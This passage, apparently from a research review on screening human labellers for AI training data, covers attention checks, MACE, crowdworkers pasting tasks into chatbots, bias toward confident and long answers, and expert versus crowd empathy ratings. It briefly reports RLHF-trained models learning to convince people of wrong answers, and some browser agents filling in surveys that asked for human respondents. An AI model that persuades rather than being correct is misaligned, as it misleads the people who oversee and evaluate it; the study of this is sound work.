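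| Started the endurance task | 19 | 7 did not take it up |
| Finished it | 12 (4 GOLD, 8 SILVER) | 7 stopped partway |

The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers.

Of the 200 workers, 62 failed an attention check that required only reading, despite their near-perfect approval records. One reason the records were so good is probably that few people who post tasks reject bad work. Zhang and colleagues did not reject any either, so failing the check did not lower anyone's approval rate. Such a record mostly shows that someone has submitted a lot of work.

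The pass mark was strict. If all three summaries counted, the test had 18 yes-or-no judgements. A worker who agrees with the researchers 90% of the time in the long run has only a 45% chance of making no more than one mistake, and a worker who agrees 80% of the time has a 10% chance. Some of the 112 workers who made more mistakes were therefore probably about as good as some who passed. Zhang and colleagues did not give the 112 any of the later tasks, so nobody knows how they would have done.

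The endurance task removed 14 more people, all because they quit or never started, not because they rated poorly. It selected for willingness to do an hour of repetitive work for $7.50, which is useful in a labeller but is different from good judgement.

### Agreement at each stage

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on three tasks with different questions and scales, so the alphas below are comparable only within a task.

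| Task | Group | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification (yes or no) | All workers, average of four rounds | 0.25 |
| | Without those who failed the attention check | 0.41 |
| Endurance (1 to 10) | 8 SILVER workers | 0.358 |
| | 4 GOLD workers | 0.443 |
| | All 12 | 0.396 |
| | 3 researchers | 0.201 |
| Comparison with a reference summary (1 to 5) | 8 screened workers | 0.534 |
| | 276 unscreened workers | 0.080 |

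The attention check made a clear difference, because people who don't read the question add noise to the agreement scores. The difference between GOLD and SILVER is less convincing. One SILVER worker submitted most batches in less time than it takes to read the article at 130 words a minute. That is a slow pace for silent reading, but this worker also agreed with the others much less than anyone else did. Without this worker, alpha for the remaining 11 was 0.454, slightly above alpha for the GOLD workers alone. The other SILVER workers therefore seem to have agreed about as well as the GOLD ones, and their single mistake on the entrance test gave the researchers little information. The hurried worker had passed the attention check and made only one mistake on the entrance test, but apparently stopped reading once the longer task began.

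Zhang and colleagues also compared the 12 workers with three researchers in the field who had no part in the study. The best pair of workers reached a kappa of 0.55 and the best pair of researchers 0.268. Twelve workers form 66 pairs and three researchers only three, so the workers had more chances of a high score. The alphas are a fairer comparison, and the workers' was still higher, at 0.396 against 0.201. But saliency is the most subjective of the six qualities, the endurance task had no answer key, and the researchers may have held more varied views about what matters in an article.

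The third task gives the strongest evidence for screening. Workers compared four summaries with a reference summary, scoring how much of each one's information appeared in the reference and how much of the reference's information appeared in it. All 12 selected workers accepted the task, and eight finished within a week. Zhang and colleagues gave the same items to 276 other workers who met the same platform requirements. Agreement was 0.534 among the screened workers and only 0.080 among the others, a gap too large to be explained by chance differences in who took part. Training and practice may explain some of it, though, because the screened workers had already spent over an hour learning to judge summaries, while the others averaged two batches each.

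### MACE and the known spammers

A project can also collect labels from everyone and look for the bad workers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), a statistical method that estimates both the correct labels and each worker's trustworthiness without gold labels. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method.

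The model behind MACE assumes that on each item a worker either knows the answer and gives it, or is spamming and picks a label by habit. Each worker has a competence θ, the chance of giving the true answer because they know it, and a habit ζ, which is how often they pick each label when spamming. If the true answer is *t*, the chance that the worker gives label *a* is

P(*a* | *t*) = θ · [*a* = *t*] + (1 − θ) · ζ(*a*)

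where [*a* = *t*] is 1 if the label is the true answer and 0 otherwise. On a yes-or-no question, someone whose habit is to guess evenly is right with probability (1 + θ)/2, so θ is the same skill above guessing that appeared in the relation between agreement and accuracy.

Suppose five workers mark an answer as safe or unsafe. Three of them always click "safe" (θ = 0). The other two guess evenly when they don't know and are right 80% of the time (θ = 0.6), and both say "unsafe". A majority vote gives "safe" by three to two. MACE gives the three "safe" clicks no weight, because those workers would have clicked "safe" whatever the truth. Each of the other two is four times as likely to say "unsafe" when the answer is unsafe as when it is safe (0.8 against 0.2), so their two votes multiply the odds that the answer is unsafe by 16. If safe and unsafe answers are equally common, the probability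 that this one is unsafe is 94%.

The algorithm receives no information about which workers are spammers. Like the reliability weighting of Huang and colleagues, it alternates between estimating the answers and rating the workers, and neither method can detect mistakes that most workers share.

Zhang and colleagues ran MACE on the labels from the 276 unscreened workers and kept those whose competence score was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 kept 19.2% of the workers, who covered all 30 batches, with an average of 2.4 people per batch, and reached an alpha of 0.380. A threshold of 0.7 raised alpha to 0.754, above the screened workers' 0.534, but left only 18 batches with any labels and about 1.2 people on each. MACE gives higher competence scores to people who match the consensus, so the high agreement among those it keeps is partly a result of how they were selected.

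Zhang and colleagues estimated that screening cost $27 for each worker on a batch, compared with $175 for MACE, because with MACE they paid 20 people on every batch and used only two or three. Two simpler methods also did little to improve the unscreened labels. Taking the median of five workers at a time raised alpha only to 0.188. Keeping only workers who had spent longer than the reading time and finished at least three batches left alpha almost unchanged.

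Testing whether MACE finds spammers requires data in which someone has already identified them. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two that kept the spammers' answers and had several people on each question. One holds safety judgements on AI conversations from 123 people, 19 of whom the dataset's creators had marked as spammers. The other is an opinion survey of 207 MTurk workers, with 40 marked as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by MACE competence, by average kappa with the others and by a third score, then removed people starting with the lowest ranked.

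On the survey, none of the three methods sorted spammers from genuine workers better than removing nobody, which classifies 81% of people correctly. On the safety data, MACE and kappa helped a little when they removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of labellers. When they removed more, the methods increasingly excluded genuine labellers with minority opinions, and the average label moved away from the genuine labellers' answers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%.

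Most of the spammers looked like ordinary labellers, and the few who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time. A filter that looks for erratic answers will miss these people, and on questions that divide opinion, someone who always gives the most common answer can seem typical. MACE is better suited to finding them because ζ can represent a fixed habit, but it also failed to catch simulated spammers of this kind on the survey. Shuffling the order of the answers reduces the problem for preference labels, but not for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". In both datasets, workers were marked as spammers based on quality checks, so some of them may have been genuine labellers.

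### High agreement and low correctness

Zhang and colleagues then picked 50 random questions from the reference task, had experts answer them, and compared the median expert score with the median from each group of workers. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.03 for the screened workers, 0.10 for the workers kept after filtering with MACE, 0.08 for eight people hired through CloudResearch, a service that recruits vetted workers, and 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

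The 95% interval for the screened workers runs from −0.61 to 0.65, which Zhang and colleagues rightly call too wide for any conclusion. An interval that wide is about what one would expect from ten questions, but the test had 50. Recalculating from the median scores for all 50, which are printed in the paper's appendix, gives about 0.33 for the screened workers, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.84 for GPT-4, nearly identical to the published figure. The screened workers' scores therefore did follow the experts' to some extent, but not closely.

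The experts agreed with each other about as well as the screened workers did (alpha of 0.52 and 0.534, respectively), but the correlation between the two groups' medians was only 0.33. That is hard to explain by random mistakes. Like OpenAI's labellers in 2019, the workers seem to have settled on a standard partly different from the experts'.

One of the 50 questions shows how this can happen. According to the reference summary, it is rare for a chief executive never to speak to the press. The candidate summary reads "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Workers had to score how much of the candidate's information also appeared in the reference, from 1 (almost none) to 5 (all of it). The experts' median score was 1, while the screened workers and the CloudResearch workers both had a median of 5. Random errors are unlikely to have put both groups at the wrong end of the scale. Many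 of the workers may have judged whether the sentence was plausible, or misunderstood what the scale was for, but Zhang and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

The screened workers' scores correlated positively with the CloudResearch workers' scores, but slightly negatively with those of the workers MACE had kept. One candidate summary described a woman convicted of trespassing at Donald Trump's Florida club as "found guilty of killing herself". Its median score was 1 from the experts, 2 from the screened workers and 5 from the MACE group. Workers within each group agreed fairly well, so a project that had hired only one group would have seen no sign of this disagreement.

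The entrance test did measure correctness in a sense, because it compared workers' answers with the researchers' answer key, which GOLD workers had matched on every question. But the test used yes-or-no questions that directly followed worked examples, and the later task asked for something else in a different format. The BeaverTails labellers had similar trouble when they moved from a 90% entrance test to the real work. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a check on correctness alongside the endurance task, in effect a sample of the actual job with known answers.

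### Cognitive tests as predictors

Another possible qualification test is the cognitive reflection test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Its questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. People who settle for the first plausible answer might also label hastily.

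For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 MTurk workers write 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and logged the workers' time and keystrokes. From these records they calculated signs of mental shortcuts, such as spending little time, writing short questions, copying from the passage, always writing the correct option first, or taking the answer from the first or last sentence. They then invited the 59 workers who had written at least five questions to take a seven-question reflection test and a verbal version that needs no arithmetic, and 49 did.

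Workers who scored worse on the tests showed more signs of taking shortcuts. The correlations were moderate, and strongest for a measure that combined all the signs. Simple models that saw only part of the material, such as the options without the question, were more accurate on questions written by workers who took more shortcuts. Malaviya and colleagues also trained models on questions from the third of workers with the strongest combined signs. These models answered 83.4% of the other workers' questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for models trained on questions from randomly chosen workers. Neither the length of the passage nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted shortcuts, which makes it more likely that taking them is a trait of the person.

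These results are only limited evidence that the tests would help a developer choose labellers. The workers wrote questions and did not judge model answers. Writers can save effort by copying from the passage, whereas judges might do so by picking the longer answer, which the study did not measure. The tests also predicted signs of haste rather than correctness. With 49 people, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.13. All 49 had already passed a spam check, so the correlation could be stronger or weaker among ordinary applicants. Many experienced online workers have seen the classic questions before, so Malaviya and colleagues changed the names and quantities, but a worker could still paste the question into a chatbot.

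### Labellers who use language models

Attention checks remain standard in projects from 2025 and 2026. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that built a dataset of preferences from several countries and made 9.4% of the training tasks attention tests. Each group of 500 annotators had to pass 85% of its tests before starting the main work, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed several quality checks.

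The usual cutoffs can be harsh or lenient because each person gets few attention checks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech labelling, the pass mark was 80%, and one annotator failed by missing one check out of three. A careful person who gets each check right 95% of the time would fail this way 14% of the time. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected judgements of posts about well-being, discarded a batch of 30 labels only if the worker failed two of its three checks, which would happen to the same careful person less than 1% of the time. Passing the checks doesn't guarantee agreement with other annotators either. Another annotator in the hate speech study passed but had an average kappa of 0.13 with the others on one of the two questions, and the project dropped this person as well.

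Language models have since weakened attention checks in a different way. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the crowdworkers hired to judge summaries passed an attention check meant to be simple and visible, despite pilots, prior filtering and a bonus for passing. The language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed it, so a worker who pastes the task into a chatbot may look more attentive than one who reads it.

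*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers rely on language models when producing text. It also cites a survey of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, in which 34% said they had used language models for open-ended questions.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded what survey participants did in the browser to estimate how many used language models. In the summer of 2025 they ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk, admitting only people in the United States with an approval rate above 98%. They suspected a participant of using a language model if the person copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted it when asked. This flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk, so the same approval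 threshold gave very different results on the two platforms. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and some who admitted it on MTurk may have been clicking at random.

Some of the older checks still worked. Only 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users answered the survey's comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, even though three leading chatbots got it right. Xu and Malkin think that the suspected users had a model write their open answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Looking for fast responses did not help, because the suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

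Preventing people from using a model was harder than detecting it. When copy and paste was blocked on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants were still suspected of using one, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, 8% of participants were suspected of using AI, compared with none when a page asked them not to, but with 50 people in each group this difference could be chance. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also asked three AI agents that can operate a web browser to fill in the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude often completed the ordinary survey but refused all 30 times when the survey requested human answers. Perplexity's agent still completed that version in 7 of 30 attempts.

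Much of this detection depends on written answers, but a preference label is a single click. If someone pastes a prompt and two answers into a chatbot and then clicks on its choice, the only evidence is the copying. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* therefore flagged participants who selected and copied the text they were labelling, as well as prohibiting AI and blocking known browser agents. Participants could still get round all three measures by photographing the screen.

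Labels that come from a chatbot could also score well on agreement. Xu and Malkin found that the answers they suspected of coming from models resembled each other more than the remaining answers did. Labellers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, so both a kappa filter and MACE would favour them over people who read the answers and judged for themselves.

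## What labellers miss in confident and long answers

Labellers can agree because they consulted the same chatbot without reading the answers, or because they read the answers and made the same mistakes, all taking a confident tone or a long answer as a sign that the content was right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested the effect of tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by changing the tone of model answers and counting the errors that labellers marked in them.

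### Error marking by crowdworkers and researchers

Hosking and colleagues hired crowdworkers on Prolific who were native English speakers with a 100% approval rating. The workers paid attention. When a pair contained a distractor, an answer the same model had written to a different prompt, they rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time.

The first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by language models and some by people. One group of workers marked which of ten kinds of error each answer contained: harmful content, poor fluency, claiming abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request and self-contradiction. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The researchers then estimated how much each kind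 of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

Workers also marked the distractors, which were answers shown under the wrong prompt, as having more factual errors and contradictions, although the mismatch adds neither. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it.

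In the second experiment, five models wrote 1,500 answers, most of them under a hidden instruction to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if talking to a child, or to use long technical words. A third group of workers confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended, though they also tended to find simple answers less assertive. The researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

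| Style the model was told to use | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

(These rates leave out refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious answers.)

In assertive answers, the crowdworkers marked about one factual error for every eleven the researchers marked. In cautious answers, they marked more than one for every two. The gap was also wider in assertive answers for misrepresentations of the request, which the crowdworkers marked in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers in 19.3%. In cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

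The researchers' percentages correspond to only 48 to 60 answers per row, so the 24.6% has a standard error of about 6 points, and the rise from 12.5% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and may have been stricter than the crowdworkers. But strictness alone would not explain the pattern, because more lenient crowdworkers should still have marked more errors wherever the researchers did, and they marked the fewest in assertive answers.

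The instructions told the error markers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker had less than three minutes to read a prompt and two answers and check both for at least seven kinds of error. Many probably did not look anything up, which left them with little besides tone to go on.

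### Scoring answers after marking errors

The workers who marked errors also gave each answer an overall score at the end. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the scores of the workers who rated only quality. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence of priming, meaning that looking for particular errors made people give those errors more weight. Some of the difference may instead arise because the same person marked the errors and gave the score, so a bad impression of an answer could affect both.

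Workers who had not marked errors gave the model Falcon 40B the highest average score, 3.79, just ahead of MPT 30B at 3.76. Those who had marked errors put MPT first, at 3.77, and Falcon second, at 3.66. They had found more irrelevant material in Falcon's answers than in MPT's (6.9% against 2.2%) and more misrepresentations of the request (8.1% against 3.1%). Checking for errors thus seems to have moved the ranking in a sensible direction, though the average scores changed by only about a tenth of a point or less on a five-point scale.

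The paper reports that the human-written reference answers, which included summaries by professional writers, received the lowest quality scores. This is true only of the workers who had marked errors, who gave them 3.50. The other group gave them 3.62, third out of five. Workers also marked factual errors in 8.3% of the reference answers, more than in any model's answers (4.2% to 6.9%). The researchers did not check these answers, so it is unclear whether the references contained more mistakes or the workers distrusted them more. A project that tested candidates by whether they preferred human-written answers to model-written ones would have failed many of these workers, perhaps wrongly.

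Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its quality score. They also offer preliminary evidence that training on preferences raises assertiveness faster than quality. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score, but the models differed in many other ways.

### Length and the lawyers in JudgmentBench

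Professional experience does not remove the problem. For *JudgmentBench*, researchers recruited 51 lawyers, 11 from two large US law firms and 40 through Snorkel AI, a data company. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause or finding weaknesses in a motion. The researchers varied the quality of the answers by telling the model to be excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance.

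The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher quality level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. That answer was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. To separate quality from length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as it had been shorter. These lawyers chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards.

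The researchers split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that comes from everything else, Q:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting gives L = 0.133, so Q = 0.070. Before the change, the excellent answers were 20.3 points above chance, and length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

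The calculation assumes that being longer helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurt it, but the experiment measured only the sum of the two effects, 26.7 points. If being longer had gained the answer 6.7 points and being shorter had cost it 20, length would account for a third of the original advantage instead of two thirds. The calculation also assumes that the new version differed from the old one only in length. If the extra words contained useful analysis, some of the 66% reflects good judgement. The researchers acknowledge this and do not call the whole figure a bias.

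The size of the length gap seems to have mattered little. The lawyers preferred the higher-level answer in 64.0% of pairs where the gap was smallest (under about 340 words) and 65.7% where it was largest (over about 960). They may have responded to which answer was longer, with little regard for how much longer.

The most senior lawyers chose the higher-level answers least often. The seven lawyers with 20 years' experience or more chose them 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. The senior lawyers may have been worse at recognising quality, or less impressed by length. The original comparisons can't distinguish these explanations, because the higher-quality answer was almost always longer. A project that scored these lawyers against the intended ranking would have rewarded a preference for long answers along with any real skill.

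### What a screen for fluency lets through

The crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment would have passed most of the screens described so far. They had spotless records, were native English speakers and noticed when an answer did not match the prompt. None of these traits shows whether a person will look up a plausible claim. Neither do the grammar and writing tests that Meta used, or Anthropic's reading of its workers' dialogues. Anthropic's crowdworkers still preferred answers with dead links.

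Measuring agreement between labellers would not have revealed the problem either. On the first set of answers, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 by Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good. Labellers who share a bias, such as trust in confident prose, agree more often.

The answers in that experiment came from 2023 models, and nobody seems to have repeated it directly with current ones, but there is reason to expect that the problem has grown. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained on human preferences. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate (how often they approved wrong answers) rose by 24.1% on reading questions and by 18.3% on programming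 problems. If a developer trains a model on the choices of people who trust confident text, the next group of labellers will find its answers harder to judge.

### Checklists and separate sentences

Lists of errors are the obvious way to draw attention to facts, and the priming result gives them modest support. In *JudgmentBench*, however, lawyers who scored answers against lists of criteria written by legal experts ranked the higher-level answer first in 54.2% of comparisons, compared with 66.9% for those who chose between two answers. They also took longer, at a median of 4.7 minutes per answer against 1.9 per comparison. On about three quarters of the criteria, the two answers got the same points. But the intended ranking nearly matched a ranking by length, so a checklist that made lawyers ignore length would have done worse on this test.

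A checklist applied to a whole answer has another weakness. A summary is usually supposed to count as faithful only if its source supports every sentence, but labellers typically give one verdict for the whole. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge each sentence in four public collections of summaries, then compared the results with the human verdicts. In two collections, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence judgements better than they matched the strict rule, and this was true for all five models. In the other two, it was true for three of the five.

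A labeller who judges an answer by the average accuracy of its sentences will let through more errors in long answers. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being false, a 3-sentence answer has a 14% chance of containing at least one false sentence, and a 20-sentence answer has a 64% chance. Both answers leave this labeller with a good impression, because on average 95% of their sentences are true.

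The human labels contained mistakes of this kind. Depending on the collection, 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained a sentence that all five models classified as false. An annotator checked 78 of these sentences against the sources and found that 61 were unsupported. The check was small, and the main analysis depends on language models that were wrong on 10% to 29% of sentences. The results still make a good case for asking labellers about one sentence at a time.

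### Sources, explanations and practice

Another remedy is to give labellers the source text, and the form they get it in matters a great deal. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people on Prolific to judge whether an AI had extracted facts correctly from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the extracted facts were false. The researchers randomly gave each person the full article, three relevant paragraphs or an AI-written explanation of the answer.

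| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted as true | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False facts that people rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |

(The last row is calculated from the two above it. If people reject a share *d* of the false facts, accuracy minus acceptance is 0.3 × (2*d* − 1).)

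Overall accuracy differed little between the groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people who read an AI explanation missed more than half of the false facts, while those with either form of the source caught about three quarters or more. A project that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this difference. The explanations were a severe test because the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes argued against it.

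*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found much the same when Prolific workers checked individual sentences written by the company's Gemini models. On the 280 sentences where the company's automatic fact-checker's confidence was lowest, workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and quoted evidence. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right and hurt when it was wrong, so it brought no reliable gain overall.

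Practice seems to have helped more. Unaided workers were right on 75.1% of all sentences in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after the pool had done more fact-checking. By then, evidence no longer improved workers' accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate. Some of the improvement may be due to selection, since Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool each time and the weaker workers may have left.

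Less evidence supports giving people more time or money. Wen and colleagues' time limits resemble real labelling conditions, but no group had longer, so the experiment can't show how many more errors people would have caught with extra time. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI had suggested, and extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### Changing the task or changing the people

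Hosking and colleagues suggest either using a trained, well-paid pool of labellers or assigning several labellers to each answer and aggregating their judgements carefully, but they tested neither. Adding more labellers won't correct an error they all share, and training works only if it teaches people to check the answers.

*Bias in the Loop* offers some support for choosing different people. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of the AI's mistakes. But this is a correlation, and more than half of the annotators did not answer the questions about their attitudes. People who like AI less might also reject more good answers elsewhere, much as the workers with three paragraphs in the study by Irons and colleagues accepted fewer facts than they should have.

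The evidence for changing the task is stronger, because researchers can assign tasks at random. Irons and colleagues recruited all three groups in the same way, yet the share of false facts caught ranged from 41% in one group to 81% in another. No study here shows a selection rule making that large a difference. However, the participants had a short article that contained the answer. Many preference labels concern questions with no single source, and the choice of labeller may matter more when someone first has to find the evidence.

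A screen could also test directly whether candidates check claims. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a study in which labellers rated how certain model answers sounded. For each language, the researchers gave 15 candidates a trial of the same task and kept the six whose ratings best matched the researchers' own. A preference project could run a similar trial with facts, in which candidates judge true and false claims with a search engine available. Each claim should have a cautious and an assertive version, and each candidate should see only one of them, since seeing both would give the test away. The difference between a candidate's accuracy on the assertive claims and on the cautious ones would show how far tone sways them, which a writing sample cannot.

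## Crowdworkers, domain experts and language models judging the same material

Screening people with true and false claims would find those who check facts, but many projects instead hire people who should already know the subject, such as lawyers for contracts and mathematicians for proofs. A degree or a job title is still a proxy for good judgement, though. To test it, a study needs experts and non-experts to judge the same items, and a standard other than the experts' own labels. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared experts, crowdworkers and language models on the same material, but only one, on empathy, could also check the experts against somebody else's answers.

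### Empathy in 200 conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 conversations in which one person described a personal trouble and another tried to help. Fifty came from each of four collections, each with its own questions about the quality of the support.

| Collection | Material | Questions | Crowdworkers |
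|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short exchanges between MTurk workers | 3, scored 1 to 5 | 2 per conversation |
| EPITOME | A post on a Reddit mental health forum and one reply | 3, scored none, weak or strong | 1 per reply, from a team of eight with up to an hour's training |
| Perceived Empathy | An account of a personal situation and one written reply | 9, scored 1 to 7 | 2 to 4 per reply |
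| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about trouble at work | 6, scored 1 to 5 | 2 to 11 per conversation |

The three experts were co-authors of the paper. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The experts answered the same questions as the crowdworkers, with only a brief overview of each collection. Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered them too. The models' scores were similar, so the main results use Gemini's.

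Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 3 against a 4. They compared the three experts in pairs, and compared the crowd's average score and Gemini's score with the experts' median.

| Question | Two experts | Crowd and experts | Gemini and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
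| Did it explore the person's feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Would the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Did it express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Did it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Was it easy to understand? | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Median over all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

(The first column gives the middle value of the three expert pairs.)

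The experts agreed most about things a reader can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Despite their years of experience, they agreed least on the vaguer questions of whether a reply was easy to understand or conveyed understanding.

Gemini's 0.60 looks slightly better than the experts' 0.58, but the comparison favours the model. Each expert was compared with one other person, and Gemini with the middle of three, which contains less individual noise. If any two experts agree at 0.58 and use the scale in the same way, the average of three has a variance of (1 + 2 × 0.58) / 3 = 0.72 relative to one expert's. A fourth expert of the same quality would then agree with that average at

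2 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.72) = 0.67

Gemini came close to the experts but probably did not match them. The crowd's 0.33 is weaker than it looks, because averaging on both sides helped the crowd's scores in three of the four collections.

The difference in training shows most clearly in replies that brush a problem aside. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever split this way. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts called dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third that it encouraged them to say more and a fourth that it demonstrated understanding.

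The 48% is a share of conversations, so the rate for individual crowdworkers must be lower. With three workers per conversation (the median) and independent errors, a 20% error rate per worker would produce about the same figure, since 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. The paper doesn't state how many of the 50 conversations the experts rated as dismissive, so the margin of error could be large. Still, a 20% rate of mistaking dismissiveness for support is high for a project training a model that people will confide in.

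Gemini did little better on this question, at 0.17 against the crowd's 0.12. A developer who replaced its crowdworkers with the model because of the overall median would have kept the weakness evident in the 48% figure.

### Trained crowdworkers and the people who asked for help

Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their scores closes the gap with experts. They cite EPITOME, whose workers practised on 100 items with feedback but still did worse than the experts at judging whether a reply explored the person's feelings.

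Their own figures favour training more than this suggests. The crowd's average kappa with the experts was 0.53 on the EPITOME questions, where the workers were trained, compared with 0.35 on Empathetic Dialogues, 0.29 on Lend an Ear and 0.23 on Perceived Empathy. The trained workers reached this agreement even though only one of them judged each reply. On warmth and concern, their kappa with the experts' median was 0.70, higher than between any two experts (0.35 to 0.56). EPITOME also had a simpler scale and shorter material, so training may not explain all of the difference.

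Unlike the other studies, the Perceived Empathy collection allows labellers' judgements to be checked against the feelings of the people concerned. Its labellers predicted how a reply would make the person feel, and the people who had described their troubles had already reported how they felt. For six of the nine questions, the crowd's scores were closer to these reports than the experts' were, with median kappas of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Pairs of experts typically agreed at about 0.55 to 0.65 on whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. The experts' scores were therefore more reliable than the crowd's but less valid by this standard.

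Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd's advantage is partly artificial. People who have just received a kind message may rate it generously out of politeness, and crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Weighted kappa penalises differences in average score, so two generous groups will agree better than a generous group and a strict one, even if the strict group ranks the replies more accurately. Comparing only the rankings would help show whether this inflated the crowd's advantage.

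If the suspicion is wrong, a developer who wants replies that make users feel heard should ask people like the users, and one who wants replies that follow good counselling practice should ask the professors. These aims can conflict, because a user may feel supported by a reply that a professional would call unhelpful.

The choice of statistic can also hide differences between crowdworkers and experts. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether the person would feel accepted, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. The F1 was 16.4 on the full seven-point scale. When they divided the scale into low and high scores, it ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on the dividing point. A project could therefore use the same ratings to report that its crowdworkers matched an expert almost perfectly or hardly at all.

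### Harmful videos and ten trained students

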